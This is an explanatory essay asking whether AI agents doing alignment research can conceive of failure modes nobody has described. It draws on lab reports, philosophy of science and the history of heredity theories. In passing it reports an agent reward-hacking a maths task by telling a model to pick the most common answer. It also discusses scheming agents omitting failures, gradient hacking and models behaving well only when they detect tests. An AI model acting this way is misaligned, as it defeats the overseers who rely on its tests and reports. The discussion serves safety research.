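# Can automated alignment researchers generate hypotheses that their training never anticipated?

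## What automated alignment researchers are and what would count as an unanticipated hypothesis

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports experiments in AI alignment with little human direction. Alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are both building such agents, and people may eventually use the agents' results to help decide whether a new model is safe to release.

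Suppose a team of AARs lists every way they can think of that a new model might go wrong, tests for each one, and finds nothing. If the list is complete, that is good evidence of safety. But if the model has a kind of fault that nobody has described, no test on the list will cover it, and the model will pass. Would AI agents tend to miss such faults because of how they were trained, and could anything make up for that?

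### Models, alignment and failure modes

AARs and the models they test are mostly language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The second, post-training, includes training on human ratings of the model's answers and on tasks with scored outcomes, such as writing code that passes a set of checks. A language model becomes an agent when developers give it tools to run programs, search the web or train other models over many steps.

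Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed" and comes from one simple optimisation step, repeated on a vast amount of computing power. Pachocki describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards, and says the hard part is generalisation, or how a model acts in situations unlike those of its training. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of generalisation and thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to test models to find out how they generalise.

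They test for failure modes, which are distinct ways in which an AI system can come to behave against its developers' intentions. One is sycophancy, in which the model gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Another is reward hacking, in which the model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For many failure modes, researchers have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AARs to work on ten failure modes that had benchmarks, including deception, power seeking and privacy violation. They chose these ten because each was widely studied and plausible in a model that people use.

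Ten is a short list, and a longer one would still contain only what somebody had thought to put there. An unnamed failure mode is one that nobody has yet described, so that no test for it exists. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty: "Without benchmarks, AARs have nothing to hill-climb against." (To hill-climb is to try one change after another and build on those that raise a score.)

### Why laboratories want to automate the work

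The main reason to build automated alignment researchers (AARs) is a shortage of people and time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that AI systems may soon speed up the work of making AI more capable, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on slow and scarce humans. AARs are also much cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

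Jan Leike of Anthropic argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. In his view, that model can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan would run. Human researchers work with copies of one generation of agent to study the next. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which draws on all the available research to judge how likely the new model is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new model, and it helps assess its own successor. A model with a failure mode that everyone missed can therefore join the research team in the next round.

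By late 2026, agents do much of the labour of AI research, while people still choose most of the questions. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic in October and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).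 METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

These figures mostly measure how much work agents do. There is less evidence about who decides what to look for, but it suggests that people do. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* rates Claude as at least as good as skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

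The agents' own hypotheses already matter. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic has built auditing agents that design evaluations and run open-ended investigations of new models, though with many limitations. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a task that looks mechanical involves choices. An agent doing automated red teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour before the public does, has to decide which behaviours to look for, and in a small way this is already generating hypotheses.

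### Three grades of unanticipated hypothesis

An unanticipated hypothesis is neither stated in a model's training data nor a routine variation on something stated there.

The first half makes the term relative to a particular model. An idea published after a model's training ends is unanticipated for that model, even though people know it. An agent that finds the idea through a web search has read it rather than generated it. An unnamed failure mode meets a stricter standard, because nobody has described it.

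The second half excludes small changes. The jailbreak tests that Chen and colleagues used hide a harmful request behind an odd string of characters, inside a role-play, or in a rewording. An agent that invents another character for the role-play has produced a new test case but not a new hypothesis. Cases near the boundary require judgement, and people will disagree about them.

Beyond that boundary hypotheses still differ greatly in how far they go, and it helps to separate three grades.

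The least demanding kind is a new combination of known ideas whose result isn't apparent from any one of them. Bowkis and colleagues give an example. Researchers know that a model can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text. They also know that an agent might carelessly give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Together, these ideas raise the new worry that a model might recognise that another AI wrote a scenario, infer from that alone that it is a test, and behave well because of it. A human reviewer would probably not think to check for clues of that kind.

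A new claim in existing terms goes further, because it cannot be derived from known facts and somebody has to guess or measure it. For example, consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant features of a request change. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that this training can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has, even though it sounds like a remedy. Any researcher in the field could have understood that claim before the experiment, but understanding it would not have told them whether it was true, and few would have had a reason to write it down.

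The most extreme case is a claim that needs a concept nobody has yet. No one can give a current example, because giving one would require having the concept. Clean past examples are also hard to find because alignment is so young, and the best available one relies on a comparison with the 1970s. Chen and colleagues' agents used a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on a single geometric direction in its internal activity. Anyone who can edit the model can remove that direction, and the refusals mostly stop. For researchers in 2024, this was a new claim in existing terms. A 1970s engineer who built AI programs from explicit rules could hardly have stated or tested it, because those programs had no learned internal activity in which a direction could represent anything.

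The grade of a hypothesis therefore depends on the concepts available to whoever is assessing it, which can favour the agents. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to gradually shift towards concepts unfamiliar to humans, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility of an "alien science" that people can no longer verify. If these forecasts come true, agents will have concepts that their human reviewers lack, which would be a different problem from a shared blind spot.

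The grades matter when interpreting evidence, because an agent's record of fluently combining known ideas gives little indication of whether it could frame a claim for which no words exist.

### Unconceived, dismissed and untested

A failure mode can be absent from a test report for several reasons, and only one of them is a failure of imagination.

Sometimes a hypothesis is unanticipated because nobody has thought of it. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford calls such a hypothesis an "unconceived alternative" when it is a serious rival that fits the present evidence about as well as the accepted theory. If we apply this idea to alignment, the accepted theory is that the model is safe, and the unconceived alternative is that it has some undescribed fault that would have produced the same clean results.

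In other cases, someone had already thought of the idea and dismissed it. Wen and colleagues report that their AARs succeeded in many directions that the human authors had expected to fail. This is useful, but the authors already knew of those directions, so the agents were correcting a judgement about known ideas. The result does not show that they could come up with an idea nobody had thought of.

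An idea may also be on record but untested. Chen and colleagues note that some failures lack benchmarks because they were too minor in weaker models to justify the effort, though they could become dangerous in stronger ones. In 2019, Evan Hubinger described a more exotic case called gradient hacking, in which a model acts during training to steer how training changes it, for instance to protect its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues mention it as something a sufficiently advanced misaligned model might do. Gradient hacking is already a known hypothesis, although testing for it may be very hard in the systems where it would matter most.

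Abundant research labour helps a great deal with dismissed and untested ideas. Anthropic suggests that the sheer number of experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work, since agents can try ideas that a person would have given up on. That is plausible where old papers, forum posts and abandoned projects provide a backlog of ideas, but there is no such backlog for failure modes that nobody has conceived of.

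Before crediting an agent with a hypothesis that nobody had thought of, one would need to search what people had already written, including the agent's training data. A failure that surprises a whole laboratory may have been described in a blog post years earlier.

### New methods and new failure modes

A new hypothesis in alignment research can be an idea for fixing a known failure or a claim that another kind of failure exists. Most of the published evidence on AARs concerns fixes.

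One method from Wen and colleagues' study shows the difference. The problem was to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. Without using labelled examples, an AAR searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true from false, and used that pattern to decide which of the weak model's answers to trust. It then refined the strong model by making small random changes to its parameters and moving towards the ones that scored better. The method was a new combination of existing techniques. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

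The agent could tell that the idea was good because its score rose. A newly proposed failure mode has no score to improve until somebody has argued that the suspected behaviour is possible and would matter, and then built a test that brings it out. Carlsmith draws a related distinction between research that people can judge by a clear metric, research they can judge by ordinary scientific experiment, and conceptual research, which they must judge mostly by thinking about it. A proposed failure mode may start as conceptual research and move to the other categories once a test exists. Whether the list of failure modes is complete may always remain a conceptual question.

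Bowkis and colleagues would class answering that question as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that lacks clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their examples include judging whether a body of research is broad enough. An AAR can therefore have an excellent record of repairing known failures while nobody has a measure of how well it finds new ones.

An agent can also display a surprising failure without proposing it as a hypothesis. On a set of mathematics problems in the Anthropic study, one AAR noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. The trick was new to the researchers, but reward hacking had long been a familiar failure mode, and people, rather than the AAR, recognised the trick as a case of it.

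### Why honest agents do not remove the concern

Much of the worry about automated research concerns scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming agent could deliberately leave a failure mode off the list. Bowkis and colleagues set aside both scheming and the case in which the research fails and everybody knows it. They argue that a third outcome remains, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents detect, and this leads developers to deploy a misaligned model in good faith.

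Missing hypotheses fit that description well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and we can explain their mistake without assuming sabotage. Later experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues stress that alignment has less room for this kind of correction, because an overconfident assessment can lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

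Better lie detection would not help either. An agent that has never thought of a failure mode can truthfully report that it tested for everything it knew of and found nothing wrong, so a monitor that checks its reasoning for deceit would find none.

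## Why ruling out the known failure modes does not show that a model is safe

A team that finds none of its listed failure modes in a model and concludes that the model is safe is making an eliminative inference. That is, it accepts one hypothesis because it has ruled out all the listed rivals. With two known failure modes, A and B, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model is safe, or it has failure A, or it has failure B.
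2. The tests show that it has neither A nor B.
3. Therefore the model is safe.

This is a disjunctive syllogism, which starts from a "supposedly exhaustive" list, as Frost-Arnold notes in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* The form is valid, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. Better tests for A and B strengthen the second line but not the first, which claims that the list is complete.

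The team could make the first line true by adding "or it has some other failure". But then the team would also have to rule out "some other failure" in the second line, and it has no test for that.

### When elimination works

Nineteenth-century physicists had two main theories of light. One treated light as a stream of particles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The other treated it as a wave in a medium and implied the reverse. Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Many took this as proof of the wave theory.

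The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem disagreed, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true. Duhem doubted that two hypotheses in physics are ever related like that, and asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Even if the experiment had refuted the particle theory outright, light could still have been something other than particles or waves. Physicists now describe light with quantum theory, which matches neither of the older theories.

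Elimination works when people know the possibilities well. If one of four fuses has blown and three are intact, the fourth is the blown one. Kyle Stanford, whose term "unconceived alternative" came up earlier, accepts that such reasoning is often trustworthy. He says we need to be reasonably certain that we have considered "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives" (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*), but not every logical possibility.

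Konstantinou complains that "plausible" and "reasonable" are vague. This matters for a safety assessment because a team could easily meet the condition by counting only familiar failure modes as plausible. That would exclude failure modes nobody has identified yet, even though nobody has assessed whether they are plausible.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen makes a related objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) to inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. We can only compare hypotheses that somebody has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe the winner, we must already think that the truth is more likely to be in the lot than outside it, and the comparison gives us no reason to think so.

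In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) state the missing premise, which is that no explanation we failed to think of is as good as the best one we have. They were answering Stathis Psillos, who thought van Fraassen was demanding proof that no error is possible. They agree that such a demand would be excessive, but say that Psillos misrepresents the argument. A safety team does not need proof either, but it does need some reason to accept the missing premise.

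Van Fraassen finds no support for the reply he calls "privilege", that we are good at coming up with the right range of hypotheses. Natural selection favoured traits that had worked in the past, which does not make our new theories likely to be true. One could defend an AAR in a similar way, since it has learned from more of the research literature than any person could read. That training is a good reason to expect it to know the recorded failure modes, but whether the training also helps with unrecorded ones is an empirical question.

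Another reply is that we have to choose from the hypotheses we have. Van Fraassen answers that circumstances can force us to act on the best available option but can't force us to believe that it is a good one. He borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night exposed. She will almost certainly die if she stays or if the jump fails, so we learn very little from her jump about how likely she thought she was to get across. Similarly, a company might release a model because it fears falling behind a competitor. The release would show which option the company preferred, but it would be poor evidence that the model is safe.

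Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the bad-lot objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. That dispute is about whether philosophers can defend a general rule of reasoning, but a safety team has the narrower problem of judging whether its own list of failure modes is good enough.

### Serious rivals instead of artificial ones

Philosophers have long known that evidence can fail to settle which theory is true, a problem they call underdetermination. Many older arguments relied on rival theories that would fit all possible evidence. For example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no observation could decide between the two. André Kukla gave a method for constructing rivals to any theory. In one of these rivals, the world obeys the theory whenever anyone is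 observing it and does something else the rest of the time.

Stanford thinks these rivals prove little. The ones made by Kukla's recipe resemble Descartes' evil demon, which might be deceiving us about everything. They threaten all beliefs equally and so give no special reason to doubt a scientific theory. The Newtonian variants just add a claim about absolute motion that physicists could leave out.

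For a language model, however, one of Kukla's rival hypotheses, "it behaves well only when observed", is a practical worry because a model, unlike an electron, can sometimes recognise a test. Evidence could contradict this hypothesis, since developers can disguise their tests or examine the model's internal activity.

Stanford's own problem does not depend on artificial rivals, because an unconceived alternative only has to fit the evidence available at the time. Frost-Arnold points out that general relativity can explain all the data Newton had, but nobody conceived of it until the twentieth century. Later evidence can distinguish between such rivals, so each case of underdetermination is "transient". Underdetermination is also "recurrent" if another unconceived rival is available each time people have to decide what to believe. Stanford argues from the history of science that we are usually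 in this position in fundamental theory. This inference is known as the new induction.

Something similar could happen with successive AI models. When researchers discover a new failure mode, they can build a test for it. But the next model requires a new decision, and it may have a different fault that nobody has described.

Many philosophers reply that the mere possibility of a rival explanation is no reason to give up a good theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Philip Kitcher's version: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Waiting for a rival explanation is riskier when deploying a model than in most science, because people may find the explanation only after an accident.

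### Giving the unknown a probability

So far we have treated hypotheses as either ruled out or accepted. Real tests are less decisive, so a team could fall back on the more modest claim that a clean result makes safety more probable. Bayes's theorem shows by how much. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the test, and a likelihood, the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses gives the posterior, the probability after the test.

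The philosopher Abner Shimony left room for ideas that nobody has had yet by including a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true.

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a model is either safe or has exactly one kind of failure. The team's priors are 0.5 for "safe", 0.2 for each of two known failures and 0.1 for the catch-all, a failure that nobody has described. A clean result has probability 0.95 if the model is safe and 0.05 under each known failure. Suppose the tests would not reveal an undescribed failure, so a clean result also has probability 0.95 under the catch-all.

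| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a clean result | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.81 |
| Either known failure | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| Catch-all | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.590 | 1.00 |

If the team leaves out the catch-all, the total is 0.495 and the posterior for "safe" is 0.475 / 0.495, or about 0.96. Including the catch-all lowers the posterior to about 0.81. This raises the probability that something is wrong with the model from about 1 in 25 to almost 1 in 5.

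The clean result also raised the probability of an undescribed failure from 0.10 to 0.16. It made the known failures much less probable, which raised the probability of every hypothesis that had predicted a clean result, including the catch-all.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help. "Safe" was five times as probable as the catch-all before the test and still is, because both predicted the result equally well. Even if the team ruled out both known failures with certainty, the probability of "safe" could not rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Ruhmkorff applies the same formula to science in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If Stanford is right that there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as our best one, the catch-all should get about the same prior as the best theory, and ruling out the known rivals can't raise the best theory's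 probability much above one half.

### Why nobody knows the catch-all's likelihood

The result depends heavily on the assumption that undescribed failures would pass the tests. If their likelihood of passing were 0.05, the same as for the known failures, the posterior for "safe" would be 0.95 and the catch-all would fall to 0.01. With a likelihood of 0.5, the posterior for "safe" would be 0.87. Some unknown failures might well change a model's behaviour enough to trip a test built for another purpose, while others would leave no trace in its behaviour.

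It is hard to see how anyone could work out the right number. A described failure predicts what the model will do, but the catch-all covers every hypothesis that nobody has proposed, and these would predict different things. Ruhmkorff illustrates this with the heliocentric hypothesis. Depending on how it is false, nearby stars might or might not seem to shift position over the year, so the bare statement that it is false predicts neither. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), calls the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

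Choosing a prior for the catch-all is also a problem. Salmon reports that Shimony advised making it fairly high, since experience has taught us that science is difficult. But according to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New theory about old evidence* (2016), Shimony declined to give a number.

Salmon's own solution is to compare hypotheses only with one another. Dividing the posterior of one hypothesis by that of another cancels the total, and the catch-all with it. In the example, "safe" starts out 2.5 times as probable as failure A and makes the clean result 19 times as probable, so it ends up 47.5 times as probable as failure A, whatever the catch-all contains. That is enough for a scientist choosing which of two theories to work on. But Salmon says explicitly that the method gives only comparative verdicts, and a team deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know how probable it is that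 the model is safe.

A comparison that strongly favours one hypothesis over another can also mislead. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which on her assumptions is more than three million times as likely if the kitchen is careless. Then she realises that contaminated test strips could also explain the results.

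The inspector looked for another explanation because five positives out of five were very improbable even for a careless kitchen. A clean safety test gives researchers no similar reason to look further, because that result is very likely if the model is safe.

John Earman suggested that a new hypothesis might take its probability from the catch-all, leaving the probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged. He called this "shaving off" and was not satisfied with it. Each new theory has less remaining probability to draw on, and the procedure does not describe scientific revolutions well. It also fits awkwardly with Ruhmkorff's point that finding an unconceived alternative may be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability, since it suggests that there are more to find. A team that has found a third failure mode missing from its list should therefore probably not conclude that few remain.

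Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all in the equations as an unknown quantity, so they can compare the listed hypotheses numerically but cannot calculate their absolute probabilities. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this method loses the standard Bayesian guarantee of eventually converging on the true hypothesis, and proposes a version that restores a form of that guarantee. Neither version gives a safety team a number to use for the catch-all.

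### When a failed search counts as evidence

A failed search for alternatives may be indirect evidence about what the catch-all contains. If many capable researchers have looked hard for a rival to a theory and found none, perhaps few rivals exist. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) gives conditions under which this reasoning is sound. Its example is the Higgs mechanism in particle physics. Physicists expected experiments to confirm it partly because they had found no other way to account for the data, although they did not particularly trust any one detailed model of it.

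When an accepted theory has fewer possible rivals, a search for them is more likely to find none. The theory is also more likely to be right, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. So finding no rivals suggests that few exist, which in turn supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, finding none always gives the theory some support.

Their proof leads to a formula for the joint probability that the theory is right and the search is empty, minus what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. If we average over how difficult the search might be, it becomes:

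Σ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ), summed over all pairs with i < k

Here yᵢ is the probability that exactly i rivals exist. If i rivals exist, tᵢ is the probability that the theory is right and fᵢ is the probability that the search finds nothing. The last bracket contains the assumption that searchers are less likely to find nothing when there are more rivals to find. If that probability is the same however many rivals exist, the bracket is zero for every pair and finding nothing does not support the theory.

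Suppose there is an even chance that "the model is safe" has one serious rival hypothesis or none. Suppose also that the model has a 90 percent chance of being safe if there is no rival and a 50 percent chance if there is one. Before any search, the probability that the model is safe is 70 percent. If the searchers would find an existing rival 80 percent of the time, finding none raises this to 83 percent. If they could never find it, the probability stays at 70 percent however long they search.

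The intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose half of the possible rivals are of a kind the searchers can find 80 percent of the time, and the other half are of a kind they can't find. An empty search then raises the probability of safety only to 0.75. Running more copies of the same agents might make them certain to find anything within their reach, but that would raise the probability only to 0.77. An empty search by searchers with no blind spot could have raised it to 0.9.

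We also can't tell which case applies from the empty search alone. Dawid and colleagues point out that failure to find a rival can also be evidence that the problem is too hard for the searchers, and may support this conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory. They assume that the difficulty of the search is unrelated to the number of rivals. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without that assumption, but proving that some support exists does not show that the support is strong.

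The strength of this support depends on one's initial beliefs about the number of rival theories. Tushar Menon has argued that the support is significant only if one chooses implausible beliefs. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that suitable beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. Such a field has a record of theories that passed later tests, which gives some idea of how often its researchers miss a rival. Alignment research is young and has little such record.

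AARs raise a further difficulty when they share weights, training data or training methods with the model they are testing. The theorem assumes that once we know how many rivals exist, the outcome of the search gives no further evidence about whether the theory is right. But a flaw in the shared training could both make the model unsafe and make the agents worse at thinking of that flaw. The assumption would then be false, and finding no rivals could even be evidence that the model is unsafe.

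## How often scientists have missed rival theories, and what that record proves

A clean test cannot show how many failure modes a list is missing, but past experience might suggest how complete such lists usually are. Alignment research is too young to have much of a record, so the best substitute is Kyle Stanford's study of older sciences. Stanford names eight fields, including chemistry, embryology and the study of disease, in which he thinks scientists accepted a theory without having thought of the one that later replaced it. He examines only one of the eight, heredity, in detail. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* reproduces his list.

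### Three theories of heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory of heredity called pangenesis, in which every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the reproductive organs. Parents pass them on to their children, whose growth they direct. As Novick and Scholl explain in *Presume It Not*, this accounted for the facts that Darwin thought most important. In his theory, children resemble their parents because they grow from particles from their parents' bodies, and a trait can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant. Darwin also believed that parents pass on changes they acquire during their lives, which the theory explained because a changed limb would throw off changed gemmules.

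Darwin took for granted that the parent's body makes the material that forms the child's body. This is Stanford's main example of a scientist missing a rival theory, notably in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006). Stanford thinks Darwin missed the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. The same hereditary material could pass down the generations and build each body in turn, so that the parent's arm has no influence on the child's arm. Modern genetics is a theory of this type.

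Darwin's cousin Francis Galton published a common-cause theory in 1875. He had transfused blood between rabbits to test whether it carried gemmules, and gave up that part of Darwin's theory when the experiments failed. Galton called the hereditary particles "germs" and the whole stock of them in a fertilised egg the "stirp". A few germs develop into the body and are then spent, while the rest stay dormant and pass to the next generation. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, summarises Stanford's view that Galton in turn overlooked two possibilities. Hereditary material could direct an organ's growth without becoming part of it, whereas Galton assumed that the germs themselves turn into organs. One hereditary unit's effect could also depend on the others.

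August Weismann developed the idea further in the 1880s and 1890s. In his theory, a substance called germ-plasm passes continuously from generation to generation, and nothing that happens to the rest of the body is inherited. He thought that cells specialise by receiving different parts of the hereditary material. According to Stanford, Weismann never conceived of a way for specialised cells to keep complete copies of it. Biologists now know that a skin cell and a nerve cell carry almost the same DNA and differ in which genes are active.

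The ideas these men missed were not especially exotic. Galton told Darwin that heredity must rest on "organic germs" and that the remaining question was "upon details & not on first principles". Galton's theory was a new claim in existing terms. He could state it in much the same vocabulary as Darwin's, yet Darwin still seems to have missed it.

### Did Darwin miss the rival or reject it?

*Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations* (Sample 2015) quotes a passage in which Stanford sees no sign that Darwin ever considered and rejected a common cause. The best evidence for this is Darwin's letter *To Francis Galton* of 7 November 1875. Galton had sent him a proof describing the new theory, and Darwin replied that it was "excessively difficult to understand" and that he could "only here & there conjecture" where they differed. He also asked where Galton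 placed the innumerable gemmules in a male animal's sperm, which suggests that he was interpreting Galton's theory in terms of his own. If Darwin had already considered and rejected the idea, he would probably have recognised it.

The same letter contains a reason for rejecting Galton's theory. Darwin was increasingly sure that the effects of using or not using a part of the body are inherited, and Galton's theory allowed for little inheritance of this kind.

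However, the biologist George Romanes, in *An Examination of Weismannism* (1893), recalls long conversations with Darwin from 1874 onwards. He says that the continuity of germ-plasm was "present to Darwin's mind as a logically possible alternative", and that Darwin wanted to exclude it by experiment. Romanes spent more than five years on those experiments, which all failed. But he was writing almost two decades after the conversations began, when Weismann had made the idea famous, so hindsight may have affected his memory. Moreover, the experiments tested whether acquired changes are inherited, and a person can doubt that they are without thinking that parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. There is therefore good evidence that Darwin did not understand Galton's version in 1875, but weaker evidence that no such idea had ever occurred to him.

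Sample objects that Stanford never explains what held Darwin back. If it was a personal quirk, the case has no wider importance. Winther (2000) argues in *Darwin on Variation and Heredity* that Darwin saw heredity as a process of development rather than transmission, which may explain it. Someone who thinks of heredity as a kind of growth has no obvious reason to look for a material that passes down unchanged. Stanford replies that the explanation does not matter, because whatever constrained past scientists, we presumably have constraints of our own. Even if that is enough for an argument about human scientists, it is not enough for one about AI.

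### Rivals that people dismissed or forgot

Scientists have also accepted false theories after considering the right alternative. In the later eighteenth century, many leading researchers thought that heat was a substance, caloric. Stanford's list includes the replacement of the caloric theory, but *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* argues that scientists had already conceived of the rival. Several seventeenth-century thinkers had held that heat is the motion of a body's small parts. The caloric theorists knew this view and rejected it, partly because heat can cross a vacuum, where there are no particles to carry the motion. (Physicists now explain this as radiation.) In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed a theory of gases very similar to the modern one, a century before most physicists accepted such a theory.

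Stanford could reply that nobody had yet conceived of the full modern theory. Frost-Arnold answers that a hypothesis can be true without being fully detailed, so the physicists' list of hypotheses included a true one.

Continental drift has a similar history. From 1912, Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had once formed a single landmass. Most geologists dismissed the idea, largely because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. They accepted it only in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor produced new evidence.

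Engineers can also forget a failure mode they once knew. Wind wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, West Virginia, in 1854, and engineers of that period learned to stiffen their decks. Later designers made decks lighter and more slender, which left them vulnerable to wind again. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could easily withstand. But its deck was unusually narrow and flexible, and once it began to twist, its movement changed the force of the wind in a way that made the twisting worse.

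These cases call for different precautions when researchers list AI failure modes. If they dismissed a failure mode because they saw no mechanism for it, as geologists did with continental drift, they should record the reason and check it again when models change. If a failure mode is on record but designers no longer connect it with their work, a thorough search of old incident reports could recover it. An AI agent that can read thousands of reports would be well suited to this. Neither precaution would have helped Darwin in 1868 if nobody had yet written the idea down.

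Frost-Arnold thinks much of the best historical evidence against trusting current theories involves rivals that people had conceived and rejected. If so, a research team could prevent many mistakes just by thoroughly rechecking rejected ideas. We can't tell how many, because both he and Stanford hand-picked their examples.

### The new induction

Stanford's argument from this history is the new induction. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, sets it out in three steps, which amount to this:

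1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to the successful theories they favoured.
2. So present scientists are failing to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best present theories, insofar as they rest on eliminative inference.

According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Some philosophers think Stanford has only restated it. Magnus disagrees, because Stanford generalises about scientists instead of theories. There was a definite number of physicists between 1800 and 1850, but nobody can say how many theories they considered, because it is unclear what counts as one theory.

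The new induction is also harder to answer than the pessimistic induction. Defenders of current science can answer the pessimistic induction by saying that today's theories are better tested, but to answer the new one they have to show that today's theorists are better at thinking of alternatives. Likewise, a record of careful, accurate testing by AARs would not answer a doubt about which hypotheses they propose.

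Magnus also criticises the broader versions of the argument. In 1785 no observation could have shown whether Newton's mechanics or Einstein's special relativity was right, because the two differ noticeably only at very high speeds. Stanford says that any theory a scientific community eventually accepts must have been a serious possibility all along. Magnus replies that relativity would have looked like a sceptical fantasy in 1785, and that physicists would have been right to ignore it. If we woke up outside a computer simulation, we would accept that we had been living in one, but that does not make the idea a serious scientific rival today.

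*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* similarly objects that Stanford never defines a "relevant" alternative. If a relevant alternative is one that is probable given how the world really works, then phlogiston and caloric were never relevant, and each field provides only one missed rival, the theory we now accept.

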